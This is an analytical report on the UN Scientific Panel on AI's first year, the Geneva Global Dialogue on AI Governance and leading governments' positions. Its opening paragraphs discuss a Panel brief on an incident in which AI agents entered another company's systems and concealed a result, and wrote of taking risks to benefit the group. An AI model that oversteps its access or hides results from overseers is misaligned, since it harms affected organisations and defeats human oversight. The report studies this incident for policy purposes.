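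Tucker and colleagues also object to the brief's language. The Panel explained that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet it compared the agents' written reasoning to "motivated reasoning", a term from human psychology, and wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues respond that an AI model's text reflects what is plausible given its training data and the context, and is not a reliable account of intentions.

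This objection is strongest where the Panel infers motives from what agents wrote, because an agent that describes its action as a "sacrifice" may be repeating a pattern from human stories. The objection is much weaker when applied to what the agents did. Logs can show that a program entered another company's systems and concealed a result, and a security team has to plan for that behaviour whether or not the program has anything like an intention.

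The two sides are also closer on responsibility than the article's title suggests. The Panel named poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and it attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment" in its note on language. An agent can pursue the wrong goal because its developer trained it badly, so misalignment and corporate misconduct can describe the same event.

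They disagree more about the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want to rely on legal liability, which already gives governments a reason to act without first settling a scientific dispute about catastrophe. The Panel discussed liability and the possible role of insurers, but saw three difficulties: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for a single firm. These are real difficulties, but they hardly apply to the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI accepted responsibility within a week of the disclosure. Liability suits breaches of that kind well. It would help much less after a disaster that bankrupted the company responsible, and the Panel is right that governments would need something else to prevent such a disaster.

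### Who has used the Panel's work

Most of the visible uptake has come from the press and the UN system. Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the brief on the day of publication in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), largely in the words of the press release. This shows that the Panel can reach an audience in China, but both companies in this story were American, so it is unclear whether Chinese authorities would welcome a similar finding about a Chinese developer.

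The UN's Economic Commission for Africa republished the press release as *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026). Republishing a press release falls well short of using the Panel's work in capacity-building, which the founding resolution encourages.

Academic uptake is small so far. The Journal of Social Encounters printed a four-page item from the July report, titled *Preliminary Report* (2026). In China, Fudan University published a commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), on 6 July.

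There is less evidence from governments. Guterres said at the launch that the July report was going to every government that morning, but that does not show that any government used it. A photograph published with the article by Tucker and colleagues shows Bengio at a Security Council meeting on AI and international security on 23 September, two days after the brief. His presence suggests that diplomats wanted the Panel's expertise available for the discussion, but it does not establish that any Council member cited the brief or that the brief affected a government's position.

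A government might later propose that countries share AI incident reports, citing the brief's point that no country sees enough cases alone. That would be better evidence of the brief's influence, but not conclusive, because the UN's advisory body had already proposed sharing incident reports in 2024.

The companies in the case changed their practices too early for the Panel to take credit. According to the OECD entry, OpenAI and Hugging Face strengthened their safeguards in July. OpenAI published its lessons for the rest of the industry in August, almost four weeks before the brief. The breach and the publicity around it are enough to explain both steps.

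## What happened at the first Dialogue in Geneva

Five days after publishing its first report, the Panel presented it at the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Most of the world's governments attended, including many that had no part in earlier talks on AI governance. Speakers made several specific proposals, but the areas of agreement the Co-Chairs later identified contain no new commitments.

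### Who came to Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to the Co-Chairs' summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United Nations also counted six heads of state or government.

Other sources give different totals. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue with Egriselda López of El Salvador, spoke of 1,800 organisations on the first day. But the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) cites the two Co-Chairs for a figure of only 2,200 participants, from over 100 countries.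 Some of these numbers probably count registrations and others actual attendance.

At least 30 of the 193 member states did not attend, by the official count, although Guterres told the opening session that "193 nations" were stepping through the door together. The turnout was still a real change. The UN's advisory body had found 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives, and even if every absent state was one of them, more than 80 of the 118 sent a delegation.

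### What the written submissions can show

The organisers had spent months consulting governments and others on what the Dialogue should cover, and received 1,532 written submissions from organisations and individuals in every region. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

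The word "rank" is slightly misleading. The questionnaire, as completed by the OECD (2026), asked respondents to select at most four options, not to put them in order. A theme presumably came first in a group if more of its members selected it than any other. This method doesn't measure how strongly respondents felt, and a ranking can hide a close result. For example, if 80% of governments had selected capacity-building and 78% had selected safety, capacity-building would have come first.

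The respondents were also self-selected, since they had to hear about the consultation, find time to answer by the end of April and believe the UN might listen. A ministry and a private individual could each send a submission, and a campaign group could encourage its allies to send similar ones. The results therefore can't show what share of the world's companies, charities or citizens would put safety first.

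The result for governments is easier to believe, because 134 of the UN's members belong to the Group of 77, which has long asked for help with skills and computing power. A random sample of governments would probably have given the same answer.

The submissions show what different groups hoped for. One question asked what would make the first Dialogue a success. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Written submission* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a civil society coalition, asked for agreed definitions of "AI red lines", meaning uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted a credible forum in which companies took part on an equal footing with governments. The Co-Chairs could largely meet CCIA's request by organising the meeting well, but only governments could have agreed on red lines, and the first Dialogue had no procedure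 for reaching agreements.

### How the organisers divided the time

The organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes and held a discussion on each theme. The UN timetable had 14 hours and 40 minutes of sessions over the two days.

| Session | Time |
|---|---|
| Opening ceremony | 1 h 10 min |
| Presentation of the Panel's report | 1 h |
| Plenary for governments, in two parts | 3 h 30 min |
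| Plenary for other stakeholders | 1 h |
| Discussions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides, in parallel | 2 h |
| Discussions on safety and on human rights, in parallel | 3 h |
| Session on other AI governance initiatives | 1 h 30 min |
| Closing "Dialogue of Dialogues" | 1 h 30 min |

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published in January by New York University's Center on International Cooperation (CIC), warned that the meeting must not become "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers avoided this by giving the government plenary less than a quarter of the time. That left three and a half hours, enough for 70 three-minute statements, so fewer than half of the delegations could speak there. The stakeholder plenary had room for about 20 speakers from among more than 1,000 organisations. Governments and stakeholders could also sign up to speak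 in the thematic discussions.

The parallel sessions were hard on small delegations. On the second morning, a country with one delegate had to choose between the sessions on safety and human rights. The delegate could watch the other session online later but could not speak in it.

A government minister and a person from outside government led each of these discussions. The leaders of the safety discussion were Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Bogantes Zamora opened with the Panel's figures on computing power, notable models and the 118 absent countries. She argued that countries with the most computing power also have the most influence over which risks get measured. This is the clearest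 case so far of a government using the Panel's work, though Costa Rica already supported the Panel, having helped to lead the negotiations that created it.

A 25-minute panel followed, with five speakers strictly limited to three minutes each. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework for AI developers with one from Southeast Asia. Officials had found some gaps but many more similarities. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian IT company, then explained why similarities on paper may not help a company much. He said that "transparency" in an international technical standard means being able to explain a model, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping evidence such as system logs. Infosys had tried to use AI to match the different rules, but found that it had to compare them control by control.

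Ahmed's example was the kind of practical detail governments could use, since two countries may both promise transparency and still require different work. But the format left little time to discuss solutions.

### What speakers proposed

Guterres made the most prominent proposals. In his opening speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. If countries tested the most capable models the same way, a regulator in Nairobi could rely on a test done in London. He did not say who should write the baselines or what should happen to a model that did not meet them.

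He was more specific about children. His AI Child Safety Pledge has three rules for companies:

- They should not offer an AI system to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight.
- Their AI must not generate sexual images of children, and they must detect, report and remove such images.
- When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to human support.

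Guterres also promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network before the meeting began. Guterres repeated an earlier call for large AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land use and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but also used the speech to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

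The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that an AFP reporter asked that day whether the child safety pledge was ready for endorsement. Tammsaar and Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, spoke of the need to protect children, but neither they nor López answered the question. Baerbock said she expected the fund to exist by the next Dialogue but could not give an amount.

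Costa Rica proposed that governments work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages before the 2027 Dialogue. Under the proposal, which Bogantes Zamora called "minimal viable interoperability", each country could introduce these at its own pace and keep its own laws. Finlay wanted a shared baseline of good safety practice, against which later Dialogues could measure progress. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, suggested linking countries' regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision, so that several countries could test a product together.

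### Four areas of "emerging convergence"

The Co-Chairs published their summary in September, about two months after the meeting. States did not negotiate the text. In it, the Co-Chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. A simple way to test each area is to check whether it specifies who should act, what they should do and when.

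| Area of convergence | Who should act | What they should do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI holds promise for development but has wide-ranging implications | Nobody named | Weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity | No date |
| Divides in computing power, data and skills affect which countries benefit | Nobody named | Invest, cooperate and share knowledge and technology, with no amounts | No date |
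| Human rights and the protection of children matter throughout AI's life cycle | Nobody named | "Consider" them | No date |
| No government, company or institution can govern AI alone | The UN, as a place to meet | Strengthen cooperation and look for possible convergence | No date |

The UN is the only actor named in the four areas of agreement, and it already has the job they describe. The last area is partly an agreement to look for more areas of agreement. None of the four requires a particular government or company to do anything, so neither could break them.

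The proposals from the floor that made it into these areas lost their details. The child safety pledge became a general concern for children, the Global Fund became "sustained investment", and Costa Rica's list became support for "interoperable approaches". The areas omit common baselines for frontier systems, environmental disclosure and red lines. They also don't mention testing models or reporting incidents, the subjects closest to the work of frontier developers.

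The Co-Chairs did not list these proposals as areas of convergence, but governments did not necessarily reject them. The Co-Chairs had to describe a meeting of 163 delegations in terms that none of them would dispute, and the rest of the summary covers the discussions in more detail. Still, the omission makes it harder to argue that these proposals should be the starting point in 2027.

Even the agreement on human rights may be weaker than it appears. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly supported AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements by Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights.

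A country may leave a subject out of a speech, especially a short one, without opposing it. Uruguay, for example, had spoken for the Group of 77 in June but stressed human rights in its own statement. The group can include only what all 134 members accept, so its silence suggests that some of them would resist strong language on rights. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will need those members' agreement.

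The EJIL: Talk! analysis considers access to AI technology, combined with the capacity to govern it, a more promising subject. It was a recurring theme in the statements, falls within the UN's work on development and could produce real commitments. Governments had also put it first in the consultation. The obstacle is money, since richer countries can easily agree that investment is essential without agreeing to provide it.

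The Co-Chairs wrote that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in NYU CIC's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). That is, governments disagreed about what to govern, what to do first and which institutions should do it.

Guterres called for a global AI governance system in his speech, but the governments at the Dialogue did not adopt that appeal. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) attributed the call to the Dialogue itself, which made the outcome sound firmer than it was.

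### Open to all, in practice

Any member state could attend, but the cost of travel was a greater burden for some than for others. The United Nations lists four organisations that helped participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry, the only government body among them. One of the German foundations offered civil society experts international travel, local transport and up to three nights in Geneva, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance*.

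Participants faced barriers besides money. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions that reviewed the meeting asked the UN to help participants get visas, especially those from developing countries. They also wanted organisers to confirm speakers properly and announce changes to panels at least two weeks ahead.

López acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were among those missing, and said language barriers were part of the reason. Interpreters worked in the UN's six official languages, which does not help people who speak only Quechua or Swahili.

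Countries also sent people of very different rank. Estonia's president spoke in the discussion on AI's opportunities. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, gave the European Union's statement. The United States, which opposes UN authority over AI, sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. A senior adviser can explain a policy but can rarely change it during a two-day meeting.

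It is harder to judge how seriously frontier developers took the Dialogue. The UN promised "AI leaders from the private sector", but its attendance figures don't separate frontier developers from other stakeholder organisations. The companies with prominent roles included Infosys and Yellow.ai, whose co-founder helped chair the discussion on opportunities, but neither is a frontier developer.

Larger companies had another reason to be in Geneva that week. Tanner and colleagues describe a new commission of heads of state, UN officials and executives, which the ITU launched in July. It first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, and its members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline, and companies can cooperate with the UN on this without accepting limits on their models.

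### How participants judged the meeting

The five civil society coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as an important start and praised the Co-Chairs. But they found the discussion of human rights uneven and thought governments and other participants had too few chances to talk directly to one another. They had asked the Co-Chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline in their summary and to list uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and some kinds of social scoring. The areas of convergence included neither request.

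Criticism was blunter at a workshop in Geneva on 8 July. In Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*, some civil society groups described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue" and asked what the UN had done with their contributions. Others thought financing was the biggest part of the AI divide for developing countries, but that it came up too rarely and seldom led to anything concrete. In its statement to the Dialogue, the South Centre (2026) similarly called on governments to carry out the commitments they had already made, with financing and measurable progress.

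Experts who met two weeks later under the Brookings Institution's rules of anonymity were somewhat more positive. Tanner and colleagues report that several were optimistic on balance, and more than one thought developing countries had been given their first real chance to shape global AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract.

The Co-Chairs made modest claims about the Dialogue's results. Tammsaar told the workshop that the main achievement was a UN platform for serious exchange, which he hoped would produce coalitions of countries willing to do more. López had said in the spring that the process aimed for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. When the AFP reporter asked her what concrete results to expect, she mentioned the summary and the Partnerships Hub, an online collection of AI projects.

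The hub contains more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, but most of the projects would probably exist without the Dialogue. López described the hub as a place for initiatives "that are already happening", and organisations had to submit their entries by 23 June, before the Dialogue began. The hub may help a ministry find a partner for a training programme, but the number of entries is not evidence that the Dialogue led anyone to make a new commitment.

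The Dialogue's more convincing achievement was giving a platform to dozens of governments that had been outside earlier talks. They heard the Panel present its evidence and could put their own priorities on record. The meeting did not require any frontier developer or leading government to change course, and there is no sign that it caused one to do so.

### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. Its Co-Chairs, Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Cha of the Republic of Korea, will have 199 days between their appointment and the opening. Tammsaar said that he and López, their predecessors, had worked for 248 days to prepare the Geneva meeting. Williams and Cha must also consult governments on common understandings, which López and Tammsaar did not have to do.

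NYU CIC's Joris de Mooij argues that the new Co-Chairs should use the Panel's work to guide their choice of themes and the structure of the consultations. This is difficult because the Panel will present its next annual report at the Dialogue itself, so governments that start consulting earlier will have to rely on the preliminary report and any thematic briefs.

In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), an article for Fortune, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay called for a formal channel to bring the Panel's evidence into the talks before May. They also want the UN to draw up a common reference baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles and the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Using wording that many governments and companies have already accepted would save time and give the Co-Chairs something more specific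 to put to governments than the Geneva areas of convergence.

Their other main request is a trust fund to pay for participation, like the one that supports the UN's climate panel. Gifts from a few foundations may cover a single meeting, but consultations that run for months are harder for small missions and groups based far from New York to take part in. Many participants will also need American visas. The civil society coalitions have asked the UN to continue online and regional consultations so that people can contribute without travelling. They also want the new Co-Chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum and hear from a wider range of people before settling the agenda. The Forum is a yearly UN meeting that falls about midway between the two Dialogues.

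## What leading governments have said and done

Williams and Cha will need wording that the United States, China and the European Union can all accept, but the three want different things from the UN. The United States rejects any UN authority over AI. China praises the UN process while setting up its own organisation. The EU values the Panel as a source of evidence but makes its own rules. None of them has visibly changed its AI policy because of the Panel or the Dialogue, and leading powers reached their 2026 agreements on AI elsewhere.

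### The American objection

The United States has not always opposed UN work on AI. In March 2024 it proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which passed by consensus. It also let the founding resolution through without a vote in August 2025, seven months into Donald Trump's second term. This was probably deliberate, since the US could have demanded a vote. According to the UN record, it demanded one that same morning on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

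The US changed its tone within a month, a shift that the Stimson Center, an American think tank, noticed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a Security Council debate that the US "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI", Axios (2025) reported. Kratsios dismissed existential risk from AI as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

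The US then voted against a UN resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the US delegation feared the resolution would be a first step towards "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The Panel is not allowed to study military AI, but this fear helps explain what came next.

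In February 2026 the US opposed the appointment of the Panel's members. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, the UN reported. She also said the US would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*.

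This describes the two bodies poorly. The Panel is not even allowed to recommend policy, so the US gives up no authority by letting it publish. The findings do not need any government's approval, so China and Russia have no more formal control over them than the US does.

The US objection makes more sense as a worry about what the bodies might become. The panel could describe a danger, the dialogue could call for a response, and a later resolution could set up an agency. António Guterres gave the US some grounds for this worry when he called in Geneva for common baselines for frontier systems, which go well beyond anything in the founding resolution. But the General Assembly could only recommend such baselines.

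Kratsios gave a different reason at India's AI summit, also in February. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he named the Dialogue as one of the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The Dialogue had held only its launch event by then, so he can't have been judging its discussions. When governments later met in Geneva, the first area of agreement the Co-Chairs identified was AI's promise for development.

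American conduct since February has been milder than the speeches. The US took part in the Dialogue, sending a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva rather than a minister. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues.

The US does accept some government scrutiny of AI. On 2 June 2026, four weeks before the Panel's first report, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. American officials have little need for the Panel's help, because they may see a new model weeks before the public does, while the Panel has to wait for published research.

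### The American alternative for developing countries

Kratsios also offered developing countries help with buying American AI, through new programmes at several US finance and development agencies and a new World Bank fund. A "Tech Prosperity Corps", part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help governments use the technology. He called this a route to "real AI sovereignty", because each country would own the infrastructure that American companies built for it.

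The offer competes directly with the UN's. Governments at the Dialogue came closest to a shared demand on access to technology, and the UN so far has only a network of training centres and a proposed fund with no published amount. A government that needs a data centre will probably take a loan from Washington more seriously than a Co-Chairs' summary.

Buyers would also take a risk, because the American government can restrict what American companies sell abroad. Tanner and colleagues cite their co-author Cameron Kerry's argument that the administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models badly damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI. A country that has no say over such decisions has a good reason to keep attending the Dialogue, even if it also takes the loan.

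### China at the UN and in Shanghai

China's statements at the UN are almost the opposite of America's. When the Panel's Co-Chairs met the Assembly on 19 June 2026, the Chinese delegation supported a leading role for the UN in governing AI, according to UN Transcripts. It warned against an "AI Iron curtain", presumably a reference to American export controls, and asked for more sharing of knowledge and open-source technology.

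These requests suit China's interests. Chinese developers produce many of the most widely used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In its commentary on the July report, Fudan University welcomed the Panel's mention of two of them, Qwen and DeepSeek.

China also hoped for "practical, effective, and actionable" recommendations, which the Panel's mandate does not allow. It wanted them to cover cooperation and development, and did not ask for advice on how to test or restrain the most capable models. China has therefore given up very little by supporting the Panel. Its support will be better tested if the Panel publishes a critical brief about a Chinese developer, as it did about OpenAI.

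China is setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials describe as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. At the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. The headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

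Observers disagree about how the new organisation relates to the UN. Tanner and colleagues see in it an ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, treat it as a Chinese contribution to a worldwide effort and recommend a system with the UN at its centre. They led the report for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and other Chinese companies. The report is useful evidence of how Chinese experts present the new organisation abroad, but it came out eight months before any country signed the agreement.

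With 29 signatories, the organisation cannot replace a Dialogue that drew 163 delegations, but it could take over some of the practical work. The Dialogue meets for two days a year and has no money to distribute, whereas an organisation with a headquarters can run courses and projects all year. If China puts staff and funds into Shanghai, developing countries will go there for training and equipment, and the Dialogue will have less to offer them. The UN's work on safety would be less affected, since cooperation on innovation is a different task.

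The UN bodies did not prompt the new organisation, because Li proposed it a month before the Assembly created them. It is less clear whether they influenced another Chinese initiative. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, a Chinese research academy invited organisations around the world to pool their resources for testing AI models. A week earlier, the Panel's report had described the lack of standardised independent testing. The report may have influenced the academy, but an international initiative normally takes much longer than a week to prepare.

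### The European Union's limited need for the Panel

The EU has been the Panel's most attentive supporter. According to the European External Action Service, the EU wanted discussions in Geneva to rest on "a credible, independent scientific baseline" so that countries would avoid a race to the bottom. Two EU members, Germany and Spain, are among the Panel's four donors.

The EU has also asked the Panel some of the hardest questions. On 19 June it asked how the Panel would keep members' employers out of its internal deliberations. Ressa answered that members update their disclosures continually and that access to meetings and documents is strictly limited. The answer gave more detail than the Panel had given before, but no way for outsiders to check it.

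The EU's own AI laws do not depend on the Panel. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before the Panel existed, and has a separate scientific panel to help enforce it. In the summer of 2026, as the UN Panel warned that safeguards were falling behind what AI can do, the EU finalised a 16-month delay to the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August as planned.

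The delay does not show that European officials rejected this warning. The European Commission proposed postponing the rules in November 2025, months before the Panel had any members, and the Panel has never taken a position on the Act's timetable. But the first report did not visibly change the EU's plans, even though the EU is the leading power most sympathetic to the Panel's evidence. The report will probably have even less effect on less sympathetic governments.

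A shared scientific baseline helps the EU mostly abroad. If a regulator in Brazil or Kenya accepts the same account of AI's risks, European rules seem less peculiar to Europe, and European companies are less likely to face competitors who can ignore those risks.

### India, the United Kingdom and other middle powers

India wants the Panel to stay within narrow limits. In June it called for "strict adherence" to the mandate, equal attention to AI's opportunities, and no "policy prescription". It had just aligned itself with a statement in which the Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations. A statement made for 134 governments often differs in this way from a member's own position, so India's own words are the better guide to what it would accept in 2027.

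The United Kingdom has focused on the Panel's methods. In February it urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. In June it asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how it would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, which the UK had helped to launch. When the July report came out, the Panel's website still had no section for rules of procedure. Even a friendly government with expertise in the subject has therefore had trouble influencing the Panel, which suggests that the Panel is independent but less open than it could be.

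South Korea offered full support, but asked for governance driven by evidence instead of fear. It wanted the Panel to establish exactly where global governance is needed, and why. This position matters more now that a South Korean diplomat, Cha, is a Co-Chair of the next Dialogue, although a Co-Chair has to be impartial.

Brazil regards the UN as the most legitimate forum for AI governance and fears that it will fragment. Canada plans to work through both the UN and several smaller groups, including the international network of AI safety institutes. France told the Panel not to be afraid to raise the alarm, two days after hosting the heads of frontier developers at a different meeting.

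Most of these governments treat the UN as one forum among several. This is sensible for a country that cannot control the outcome in any of them, and sending a delegation to each costs little. A supportive speech at the UN is therefore weak evidence of where a government will commit its money or political capital.

### Where the leading powers reached agreements

In 2026, the leading powers held several meetings on AI that were smaller than the Dialogue and included either frontier developers or governments with real control over the technology.

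| Meeting | Date in 2026 | Main result on AI | Panel publications by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian | 15–17 June | Declaration on a safer digital space for minors | None |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington | 25–26 June | Joint statement by 35 countries on AI and growth | None |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai | 17–20 July | 29 signatories for the new Chinese-led organisation | July report |
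| US–China summit | September | Bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | At least the July report |
| Trump–Xi talks, Shenzhen | November | Spoken agreement on the need for guardrails | July report and September brief |

France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Salesforce to the G7 summit, where they discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over lunch. The Dialogue has nothing comparable. The G7 leaders called for AI systems suited to a user's age and for joint measures against AI-generated child abuse images. Guterres proposed similar rules in his child safety pledge less than three weeks later, so any influence would have run from the G7 text to his.

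Pax Silica is a US-led group that aims to secure the supply of chips, AI technology and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration, so it has no more legal force than the Global Digital Compact, but it does have money. On 1 July, the day the Panel published its first report, the US State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each to speed up shipments of chips and minerals. The pilot will involve Panama's ports and customs authorities.

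Ten new partners joined Pax Silica in June, bringing the total to 24 signatories. They included the EU, Germany, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica had helped to negotiate the founding resolution, and El Salvador was about to co-chair the Dialogue. Both small states have put a lot of work into the UN process, but they evidently do not see it as a substitute for a place in the American supply chain.

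The Panel had not yet published its report when the two June meetings took place, so neither can have drawn on it. Panel members may have advised their own governments beforehand, but a simpler explanation for the agendas is that governments had been worrying about children's safety online and the supply of chips for years.

The talks between the United States and China matter most because developers in these two countries build nearly all of the most capable models. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine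 Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The Panel can't claim much credit for this either. Military decisions lie outside its mandate, and Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is more plausible that the Panel influenced the incident channel, since it argued in its September brief that AI failures cross borders and that no country sees enough of them alone. But the UN's advisory body had proposed sharing incident reports two years earlier, the G7 had discussed the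 idea in June, and both governments had seen such an incident in July, when Hugging Face was breached. The Panel's influence would be much easier to see if the two countries adopted its definition of loss of control as the trigger for using the channel.

### What a missing citation can show

In their detailed account of the summer's meetings, Tanner and colleagues report no mention of the Panel or the Dialogue in the results of the G7, Pax Silica or Shanghai meetings. The one clear link was made at the UN, where France told the Assembly about the G7 summit when it met the Panel's Co-Chairs on 19 June.

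Leaders' statements do not reliably credit relevant work, so the G7's silence about a UN body would be weak evidence that the body lacked influence. In May 2026 the G7 updated the reporting framework of its own Hiroshima AI Process, through which developers describe how they manage risk, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention that process.

Officials may also use the Panel's work without saying so. An American negotiator who found the September brief helpful would have good reason not to mention it, given what Lovelace and Kratsios have said in public. A Chinese negotiator might readily cite the UN, but it would be just as hard to tell whether the Panel's work had influenced them, because China benefits from appearing to support the UN.

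The dates and origins of the agreements are therefore better evidence than the missing citations. They practically rule out any influence of the Panel's reports on the June meetings and make influence on the Chinese-led organisation unlikely. The reports may have influenced the US–China talks, but this is unproven. The breach itself, the rivalry between the two countries and fear of an accident are enough to explain why they started talking.

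### The vote of November 2026

A vote in late November gave the clearest sign of what governments may do next with the UN process. Russia proposed a resolution on the first year of the Panel and the Dialogue in the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian media put the abstentions at 42. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

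Much of the draft was familiar. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and supported both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. According to *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, and one of its 13 paragraphs required respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The resolution the US proposed in 2024 contains almost the same wording on human rights.

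Russia's draft resolution on AI also stressed technology transfer and digital sovereignty, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). During the negotiations, other governments accused Russia of starting a parallel process, giving too much weight to open-source technology and quoting selectively from the Co-Chairs' summary of the Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said his delegation had removed the most problematic passages.

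The complaint about selective quotation shows that states are using the summary, though not in the way its writers would have wanted. States neither negotiated nor adopted it, yet within about two months they were arguing over which parts of it belonged in a resolution. This gives governments a reason to watch the wording of the next summary more closely, which could make it blander.

Opponents gave several reasons for their votes. The US objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence another UN digital process, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before the real discussions had begun. Canada raised mostly procedural objections on behalf of itself, Australia and New Zealand. Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Paraguay voted against the text too. Chumakov said some states opposed the text because they did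 not want it to express concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology.

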